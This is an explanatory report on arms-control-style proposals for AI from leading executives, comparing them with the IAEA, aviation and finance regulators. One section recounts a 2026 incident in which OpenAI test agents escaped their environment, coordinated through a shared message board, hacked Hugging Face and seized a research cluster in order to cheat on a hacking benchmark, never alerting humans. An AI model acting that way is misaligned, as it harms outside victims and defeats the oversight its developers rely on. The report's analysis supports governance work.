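# Arms-control proposals for AI from technology leaders, and what governments could do with them

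## What arms control is, and why AI executives began to invoke it

Arms control means that states agree to limit weapons or dangerous technologies, usually with some way to check that each side complies. The best-known agreements cover nuclear weapons and date from the Cold War and the decades after it. In 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked governments to help restrain the technology their companies build, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a request of their own. Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. How well that model works for AI depends on what an arms-control agreement consists of and the conditions under which states have kept one.

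### The parts and kinds of agreement

A typical nuclear agreement has four parts: a limit, a declaration, a means of checking and a response to violations. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had all four. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each government declared its missiles, bombers and warheads to the other, and inspectors visited the other country's bases to check these declarations. If one side violated the treaty, the other could stop complying too, but there was no court to enforce it. Roughly this happened in 2023, when Russia suspended its participation and the United States stopped handing over its data. The treaty expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it.

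That weak-looking sanction is the normal one. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed attempts at arms control since the nineteenth century and concluded that an agreement's legal status has little to do with whether it holds. Reciprocity matters far more, because states keep to a limit for fear that the other side will answer a breach in kind. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always brought a violation by the other.

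Arms-control agreements differ in what they regulate. Arms reduction and its milder form, arms limitation, deal with weapons that states already own. The SALT treaties of the 1970s limited the growth in missile launchers, and the later START treaties cut their numbers. Non-proliferation tries to stop a technology from reaching new owners. The main agreement is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which also provides for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect civilian nuclear sites. Confidence-building measures lower the chance that an accident or a misreading leads to war, and they need not limit any weapon. The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, for example, set rules for how the two navies behaved near each other. All three types have AI counterparts, such as a ceiling on the size of models, controls on who may buy advanced chips, and a channel through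 which governments warn each other of dangerous events.

### What an AI agreement would measure

Inspectors cannot count AI the way they counted warheads, so many proposals rely on a measurable proxy. This is usually training compute, the total number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 on the legal blog Inside Privacy. Barnett (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes that governments could require developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, monitor those runs, or ban them. Policymakers are most concerned about frontier models. These are the models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model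 that was at the frontier last year may not be now.

Compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer calculations. If the requirement falls by a factor *f* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C*/*f*^*t* after *t* years. A widely used estimate for 2012 to 2023 puts *f* at about 3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it between 16 and 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. The estimates are not fully comparable, since the older one covers only the first stage of training, but the gap between them matters a great deal. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 10^25 in two years at the lower rate and under 3 × 10^22 at the highest, so a fixed ceiling that just blocks it now would soon allow it.

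The terms "open-weight model" and "recursive self-improvement" also recur in the proposals. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it and no one can recall it. As of November 2025, such models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems taking over the work of designing and training their successors, with less human labour in each round. If it goes far enough, capabilities could grow too fast for any negotiation to keep up.

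### When states have kept such agreements, and how AI compares

Lamberth and Scharre sort the conditions for successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how each state weighs a weapon's military value against what they call its horribleness, meaning whether it seems inhumane, indiscriminate or destabilising. Military value tends to outweigh horribleness. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible than chemical ones, yet most states have given up only chemical weapons, because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful to the states that hold them, and nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. For arms control to be feasible, the parties need a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, the ability to keep to it, a way to verify that others do, and the participation of every necessary country, preferably a small number.

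AI does poorly on most of these criteria because it is a general-purpose technology that private companies develop mostly for civilian customers. Many militaries regard it as potentially decisive, which weakens their desire for limits. It is also hard to define what to prohibit, since a ban on all military AI would resemble a nineteenth-century treaty against industrialisation. Verification is even harder, because a software system's abilities are not visible from outside and a state could install an update after inspectors leave. Inspections thorough enough to detect this may also reveal information the host needs to keep secret. Because the technology is so widespread, an agreement would also need a great many signatories.

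Arms control looks more feasible if it limits something narrower than AI in general. Lamberth and Scharre point out that nineteenth-century states never tried to control chemistry but did restrict exploding bullets, and that AI has one part governments can see and count, its chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States together control about 90 percent of the market for the machines that make chips. Controls could work even if some chips got through, because a cheat would need large quantities. The training of frontier models therefore comes much closer than AI in general to meeting the conditions on clarity, verification and numbers. This advantage lasts only until training ends. A finished model needs far less hardware to run, and it can leak, as Meta's LLaMA did when someone posted it on an internet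 forum in 2023.

Their article concerns military uses of AI, whereas the proposals of 2026 mostly concern civilian companies training general models. The desirability of limits looks different for these models. States have more reason to limit them, because the feared harm may fall on the country that builds them as well as on its rivals, but also more to lose by doing so, since the same models drive medicine, software and economic growth.

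### From a presidential summit to the laboratories

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons was already familiar when Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued for it at length in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). Kissinger had negotiated with the Soviet Union as US secretary of state, and Allison is a Harvard political scientist. They recount that in 1946 the United States proposed to hand its atomic weapons to a new United Nations authority that alone would possess them, and the Soviet Union refused. More modest measures worked later, once both sides saw that neither could win a nuclear war and that both would suffer if the weapons spread.

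Kissinger and Allison drew a warning from this about the AI proposals of the time, including Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause. They argued that such plans required leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and that no great power had ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival would use to threaten its survival. They also thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because companies rather than governments were driving it, its digital products were hard to observe, and it was advancing too quickly for the kind of negotiations that had taken decades for nuclear weapons. They proposed that the United States and China, which they considered the only two AI superpowers, start talking at once, beginning with a private conversation between Presidents Biden and Xi and an advisory group of scientists from both countries. An agency comparable to the IAEA would come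 only later.

By July 2026 some arms-control specialists had turned their attention to AI companies. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can write rules, by deciding whether and how to release a model. They call for anticipatory arms control, which means seeking restraint before armies depend on a technology or it becomes hard to restrict. Part of their reasoning is that existing arms control is in poor condition. New START had lapsed, and the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document, after negotiators had struck every reference to AI from the draft. In April, Shaw, Herzog and Potter had brought more than 100 people from laboratories, governments and universities to Asilomar in California, where biologists met in 1975 to discuss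 the risks of recombinant DNA.

Early arms control has a mixed record. States banned blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed before anyone had deployed them, and Lamberth and Scharre suggest that armies more easily give up weapons they do not yet rely on. But early rules can fail to cover the ways a weapon is later used. Governments outlawed poison gas in projectiles before the First World War, and the German army released it from canisters at Ypres. The laser ban avoided this problem by prohibiting a purpose, blinding people permanently, rather than specific hardware. AI models have so many uses that it is hard to specify in advance which purposes to prohibit.

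Shaw and colleagues were concerned about people misusing AI, or relying on it too much, in connection with nuclear and biological weapons. That same month, a different kind of event changed the tone among executives.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent here is a model that works through a long task by itself, running commands and reading the results. No person had told the agents to attack anyone.

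OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to weeks earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in an internal software store that all of them could reach. OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation, but over the following weeks they used the store as a message board and found ways through it to the open internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but its significance did not reach the people who handled the outage on 4 July, when the agents' heavy traffic knocked the store offline. Engineers rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed.

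The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which a model must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some have no known solution. To see what its models could do, the company ran them without the safeguards it applies to public products. By 8 July agents stuck on unsolvable tasks had built a new message board. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face passwords left exposed online. On 11 July agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by the next day they had spread through much of its infrastructure. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The remaining agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster before an alert on 19 July led the company to stop the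 tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that it was responsible for the breach.

OpenAI then let in two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95 percent were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The agents divided up the work, and some ended their own runs and failed their tasks to gather information for the others.

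The agents did all this to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to compute the flags without solving the exercises. Their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to check the method as well as the answer, so they searched for clues about the grader, including on Hugging Face. OpenAI's grader did not check the method, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

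The most telling finding for the wider argument, reported by Wijk and colleagues, is that agents often wrote that the attack lay outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, and then carried on. A few refused. One vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a dataset, calling it social engineering, while the hacking continued. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of an agent doing so. The findings are limited because the investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the material. Their agreed scope also excluded whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern and how training had produced it.

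### What the executives took from it

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused part of its training. Altman said on a podcast that it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", Forkast reported. In another interview, he said that the world might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw it as a turning point because, she wrote, it was the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out (Toner, 2026).

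In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the incident and the start of recursive self-improvement as his two reasons for slowing down. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents, more capable but just as misaligned (acting in ways their developers did not intend), could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast assumes that safeguards do not improve while capabilities grow. He also denied that OpenAI alone was at fault, since milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

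The affair can also be read as one company testing its models without adequate protections, a problem that could be fixed by adding them, without a treaty. OpenAI's own findings support this reading. The company later measured the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT product could cut it by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had also not monitored the models' written reasoning during these tests. It says the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, though by then it had tuned the monitor to this kind of behaviour in hindsight. The affair had a real victim that had gone to the police, which is hard to reconcile with the view, reported by Fortune (2026), that it was a marketing stunt.

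Still, the incident strengthens the case for limits by making the danger easier to picture. It also raises a question about compliance, because a laboratory that cannot keep its agents inside a test could break an international agreement without anyone deciding to. Something similar happened in August 1940, when German bombers hit central London by mistake and the restraint that Britain and Germany had shown over bombing cities collapsed within weeks. Verification looks no easier than before. OpenAI itself did not notice what was going on until 19 July, and an inspector who depended on its declarations would have learned of it no sooner.

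The executives' appeals began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Hassabis had published a plan for a US-led AI watchdog a week earlier, on 14 July. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he described the Trump administration's sudden freeze on Anthropic's strongest models in June as the "wake-up call". In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman based his case on the speed of progress and on models that were becoming superhuman in many respects, rather than on a single event.

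Competition turned such concern into talk of arms control. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, and a country that does so may lose ground to China. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, experts told Nolan (2026) that the laboratories therefore wanted a neutral, government-backed party to confirm that a slowdown was real and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Some of them proposed extending this to rival states through mutual limits and verification, as in nuclear arms control.

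## Sam Altman's proposal for an international body modelled on the nuclear watchdog

Sam Altman was calling for an international body to oversee AI three years before the alarms of 2026, and he has usually compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). His proposal has changed considerably. In 2023 he proposed an inspectorate with authority over anyone who built sufficiently advanced AI. By July 2026 he was proposing a US-led forum that would give countries access to frontier models if they followed its rules, and by September OpenAI was asking for technical standards that each government could adopt or ignore.

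### From an inspectorate to a club

Altman published the first version of the proposal in May 2023, a week after urging Congress to license large models. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would eventually have to answer to an international authority. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The authority could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they released a model. Tracking computing power and electricity use would help it find the projects above the threshold. Developers below the threshold would need no licence, and each country would still decide what a chatbot may say.

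The post also suggested an agreed limit on the yearly growth of frontier capabilities, backed by the new authority. This was an early version of the speed limits others in the industry proposed in 2026, though the founders did not explain how anyone would measure a year's growth. They thought that stopping development altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They wanted companies to adopt parts of the system voluntarily first, then individual countries to do so, and an agency to follow later.

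That plan did not distinguish friendly countries from hostile ones, but Altman did in a *Washington Post* article of July 2024. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* summarises the article as describing a race between democratic and authoritarian visions of AI, with the United States on one side and China and Russia on the other. Altman returned to the nuclear comparison at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that the world might need "something like an IAEA" and that it would have to respond quickly as circumstances changed. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) also reports his warning that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin".

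On 17 June 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had lunch with AI executives at Évian in France. Altman spoke first among the executives and, according to PYMNTS, asked for an international forum that would set standards for testing, give impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and help nations cooperate. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later described a space for "the different democratic countries" and hoped that common standards would help them keep their access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

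Access was a major concern because the Trump administration had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models days earlier. US allies now knew they could lose a technology they relied on overnight, as American companies could lose their foreign customers. A common standard offered both some protection. Amodei, who was also at the lunch, wanted cooperation to include structured access to models and a trade in chips that excluded China, according to Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic, DeepMind, and the G7*. The leaders made no binding commitments.

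Altman set out the bargain two weeks later in the *Financial Times*. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his plan for a forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". The forum would include government representatives and independent experts, and would supervise the laboratories to keep commercial pressure from driving them into an unsafe race. According to *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026), from the Portuguese news site ECO, countries that adopted the forum's standards would get stable access to the most advanced models in return. Without such an arrangement, Altman expected governments to impose their own restrictions and the world's AI to fragment. He said companies should not be in charge, writing that "citizens and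 their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026).

This plan is in some tension with his warning in New Delhi, since the forum would put one country at the centre of the system. It would also suit OpenAI commercially, because the reward for good behaviour is the product that OpenAI sells. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* adds the worry that a complicated certification process would be much easier for large companies, which already have the lawyers and security staff to get through it, than for start-ups. These are reasons to look closely at who would write the standards, though they do not make the plan wrong. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and the results are enforceable.

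OpenAI's next version, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, was weaker on that point. It came out on 21 September 2026, two days before Altman addressed the UN Security Council. The company now wanted the United States to lead work on international technical standards, through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a network of safety institutes in countries including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya. The standards would cover how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, when automated research should trigger a human review, and how to classify and report incidents. OpenAI said they "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). National governments would decide whether to write them into law.

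The proposed body had thus changed from an inspectorate that could restrict a model's release to one that recommends how to measure models. OpenAI still wanted binding rules, but now in the United States. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), published on 9 September, Lehane calls for mandatory national safety requirements and for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop. He argues that the country needs credible rules of its own before it can lead others.

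### How the IAEA works

The IAEA was founded in 1957, and its statute gives it two jobs that are in tension: promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checking that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later turned these jobs into a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency inspect all their nuclear material, and in exchange they can obtain civilian nuclear technology. Article III of the treaty forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to these states unless IAEA safeguards apply. The five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) do not have to accept inspections, though all of them have voluntarily opened some civilian sites.

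Safeguards begin with a declaration. A state tells the agency what nuclear facilities it has, how they are designed and how much material each one holds, and then reports every significant change. The agency checks these reports much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each part of a plant it calculates

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

The gap is rarely zero, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes. It matters if it could conceal a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for one bomb. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

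Inspectors then visit to check whether the records are accurate. They count and weigh items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. Since 1997, states have been free to adopt an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit places the state did not declare as nuclear sites. If the inspectors find a violation, the agency's board of 35 governments can report the country to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot impose serious punishments itself, so sanctions depend on the council.

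The IAEA found signs of undeclared plutonium in North Korea, but the international response failed. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples indicated several operations, and therefore undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused to let them examine two waste sites, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. North Korea left the agency the following year. The council imposed economic sanctions only in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. In 2023 Quartz cited North Korea as a reason to doubt that an IAEA for AI would do much good, along with budget cuts that had made it hard for the agency to keep up with inspections. A better inspectorate for AI would not by itself fix the kind of failed response seen in North Korea's case.

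### What an AI agency would count

Altman has never published a detailed design. The most developed academic design is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. It copies both parts of the nuclear system. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether companies and states followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would correspond to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant.

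The agency would grow in stages. National safety institutes would test new models and agree on testing methods, which regular AI summits would turn into shared standards. At first, the agency would only check whether companies had published what they had promised to. Remote monitoring of data centres would come next, and finally trial inspections. Belfield does not expect this to be quick. The IAEA's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding.

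In this scheme, chips correspond to uranium and training a model corresponds to enrichment. The comparison has merit because chips are physical, expensive and scarce. Belfield notes that many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The controls could also be narrow, since the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips. And because chips go out of date within a few years, a country could not escape the controls by stockpiling them. Belfield answers critics who object that AI is intangible software by pointing out that even though the finished model is intangible, the process of making it is physical.

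The declaration would list large data centres and their chips, and give advance notice of every training run above a threshold, for which Belfield uses 10^26 FLOP. An agency could then adapt the nuclear calculation by comparing the computing work a data centre could have done with the work its owner declared. A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second but achieving 40 percent of that in practice, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If 5 percent of its work went undeclared for a year, that would total about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than half of such a run.

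Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty at large plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors use cameras and seals to compensate, and an AI agency would need equivalents.

An owner could divert chips by smuggling them to an unregistered site or by using them on site for an undeclared training run. A physical inspection could find that smuggled chips were missing. An undeclared run is harder to spot, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors can judge what uranium is for by measuring its enrichment, which is no more than 5 percent in the fuel for most power reactors and about 90 percent in weapons. They cannot separate AI models by purpose in the same way, because a model that helps engineers find and repair software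 flaws can also help someone exploit them.

The nuclear analogy fails most clearly after a model has been trained. Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place, so a theft leaves a measurable shortfall. A thief can copy a model and leave the original where it was, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. An agency could therefore keep accounts of chips and calculations, but it would have to protect models through security standards at the companies that hold them.

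The amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model also falls as algorithms improve, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2040 as it is today. Belfield concedes that the design would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites. MIRI's estimate of algorithmic progress suggests that the first may already be happening. The agency would then have to lower its threshold repeatedly, covering more companies and data centres each time.

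### Who would accept inspection, and for what reward

The nuclear bargain mainly restricts countries without the bomb. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading countries, because the feared accidents would begin in their laboratories. In this respect, Altman's 2023 plan required more of the great powers than the IAEA ever has. His 2026 forum is closer to the IAEA, in that a leading power would offer other countries technology on conditions. But Altman also wants the forum to supervise the laboratories, and the best-known of these are American, so the United States would be leading the body that polices its own industry.

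The Security Council would be little help, because the United States and China are both permanent members and could veto any action against themselves. Belfield's agreement avoids this problem because its members could stop shipping chips without asking the council. That threat would be serious for countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import advanced chips in large numbers, but much less so for China, which already faces American export controls. Belfield answers that his system would at least give China a way to get those controls relaxed.

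Altman offers access to models, which is a stronger incentive than chips in that it is easier to withdraw. A company can switch off a customer's access in an afternoon, as the June freeze showed. But it is a weaker incentive in that a model is valuable only to the extent that it is better than the best available substitute. Since open-weight models trail the closed ones by less than a year, a country outside the club would lose months of progress, and a country with strong developers of its own might lose nothing. The offer would probably attract states that depend on American AI, but it has little to give the states most able to start a race.

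### Aviation and finance as models

In the *Financial Times* Altman also named aviation safety rules and international financial standards as precedents, and by September these were the ones OpenAI emphasised. They work differently from the IAEA. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, writes safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft, but its standards matter because a country may refuse planes from a state that does not meet them.

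The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, uses similar pressure. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with them. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), a former designer of anti-money-laundering standards argues that the FATF is a better model for AI than a treaty, because it changed behaviour on a large scale without decades of ratification. At the G7 lunch, according to Semafor, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, preferred to compare Altman's forum with the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The G20 governments set up the board after the 2008 financial crisis. It brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, which agree on recommendations and carry them out under their own laws.

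Belfield observes that aviation and finance bodies certify jurisdictions, while the IAEA monitors individual projects and facilities. Certifying a jurisdiction is easier to negotiate, since no foreign inspector has to enter a company's data centre. In 2023, researchers led by Robert Trager proposed an AI organisation that would certify jurisdictions. Altman's July forum, which Axios describes as certifying both countries and companies, would combine the two approaches.

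The aviation model is weak because it depends on something crossing a border. A country can turn away an uncertified aircraft or AI product, but not a model that a company keeps for its own research. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were copies of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the threat of losing foreign markets might have done nothing to keep them in their test environment. OpenAI's September plan partly addresses this gap. In *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, Curi (2026) reports that a company official said the standards for reporting incidents should cover those that happen in testing, before any release. But a report comes after the incident, and the plan lets each government decide whether to require one.

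### Whether a club of democracies is enough

A few days before the G7 lunch, Jordan Ryan argued against a closed group in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). Ryan was responding to a similar plan by Amodei, but the argument applies equally to the forum Lehane described. A pathogen designed with the help of AI would also threaten countries outside the coalition, and a loss of control might begin in one of them. Inspectors need to go where the danger is, which may not be where governments already trust each other. Ryan also doubts that countries will obey rules they had no part in writing, particularly developing countries with weak health systems and poor cyber defences, which have a great deal to lose.

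Events in July gave some support to this view. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, the UN opened a dialogue on AI governance among all 193 of its members in Geneva, and less than two weeks later Xi Jinping presented a China-led cooperation body in Shanghai, aimed at the Global South. Countries that disliked the terms of an American forum would have an alternative. If the China-led body also offered them capable models, the threat of exclusion from the American forum would be much weaker.

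There is still a practical case for starting small. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, because of the general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls, and American fears that Chinese inspectors would be spies. The countries that dominate the chip supply chain are all US allies, so a few governments could begin without waiting for the rest. They could require safer testing from the laboratories on their own territory, where the July incident happened. But they could not assure those laboratories that Chinese competitors were under the same restraint, and fear of competitors led the companies to ask for a referee.

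Altman answers doubts about cooperation between rivals with the history of the IAEA, which began its work while the United States and the Soviet Union were still building up their arsenals. On SiliconANGLE's reading, he takes this as proof that hostile powers can govern a dangerous technology together. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the US–China rivalry rules out an agency altogether, but it is a much less convincing defence of a club of democracies, because the Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA. China belongs to the IAEA too, as well as to the civil aviation organisation, the FATF and the Financial Stability Board, so none of the bodies that Altman or Carney cited as models is limited to democracies.

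The early IAEA also did nothing to slow the nuclear arms race, and it was not designed to. The American stockpile grew from about 5,500 warheads in 1957 to more than 31,000 in 1967, while the agency was writing its first rules for civilian reactors. An AI agency on the same pattern could inspect dozens of countries that import their models without slowing the race between the leading developers.

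## National testing and licensing as a first step: the plans of Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis

A government can promise other countries only what it can make its own companies do. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires every member to pass a criminal law that binds its citizens and firms, because private factories handle most of the relevant chemicals. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, but Congress passed the necessary law only in October 1998, and international inspectors did not enter an American commercial plant until 2000. Private companies also control most frontier AI, and Congress has not yet passed a law that would let the government test a model or block its release.

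In the summer of 2026, Amodei and Hassabis both proposed ways to fill that gap. Amodei wanted a government regulator that could block a model, and Hassabis wanted a body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee. In *AI*, the leadership scholar Barbara Kellerman infers that Hassabis chose to begin in one country because he knew how hard global cooperation would be. Amodei hoped that democracies would later coordinate their domestic rules so that a company could meet compatible standards everywhere.

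### Amodei's aviation-style regulator

Before 2026, Anthropic mainly backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. It supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains that stricter rules would have come too early because nobody knew what form the risks would take. Citing Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, he writes that a fixed list of requirements can easily direct 95 percent of the compliance work to things that matter little and leave out some of the biggest dangers.

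He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments and banks. He now wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. A qualified third party would have to test any model above a threshold of training compute. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed an unacceptable danger, the government could block the model's release or reverse it.

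Amodei would confine that power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft, hire people to attack their defences, and promptly report incidents in the four areas. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The private version, which Amodei calls a "regulatory markets" approach, could grow faster than an agency, but testers may be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

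The narrow scope would spare most AI companies, but the government would have to keep lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improve. The government also could not reverse the release of an open-weight model. A check at release would have come too late for the July incident, which mostly involved an unreleased model.

Amodei presented the plan as a first step. He wrote that governments might need harsher measures if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

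### Hassabis's self-regulatory body

Hassabis modelled his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. A broker that deals with the public must normally join FINRA, pay its fees and follow its rules. FINRA can fine or expel a member, and expulsion ends most of a broker's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

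The leading AI companies would fund the new body. Fortune (2026) reports that independent technical experts and members of the open-source community would sit on its board. The body would write benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to decide which models counted as frontier models, then test those models for safety and security. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the tests uncovered a major risk, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), whereas Amodei's June plan had no similar provision.

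A benchmark measures what a model can do, so it accounts for better algorithms, which a compute threshold cannot do. But someone has to run the tests before anyone knows whether the rules apply, so a developer could stay outside the rules by declining to hand over its model. Amodei's threshold avoids this problem because a developer knows before training starts how much compute it plans to use.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* finds that Amodei and Hassabis differ mainly over the government's role. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the day it was set up, while Hassabis wanted voluntary reviews that could later become a requirement for selling a model.

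| | Amodei, June 2026 | Hassabis, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of training compute | Those that benchmarks identify as frontier models |
| Who tests | A government agency, or private testers it authorises | The standards body |
| Who decides on release | The government | The developer at first, possibly the body later |
| Who pays | Left open | The leading AI companies |
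| When the rules bind | Once Congress passes them | After a voluntary period, if the government makes them a condition of market access |

Hassabis's plan could start sooner than Amodei's because a private body needs no act of Congress to receive models from willing companies. He hoped to have one running by the end of 2026. Making its decisions binding would be harder. According to Bloomberg, the SEC would supervise the new organisation, and Fortune points out that it is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them. But the SEC specialises in areas such as brokerage and knows very little about biological weapons, so the body would have to either rely on a supervisor without the relevant expertise or wait for Congress, as Amodei's regulator must.

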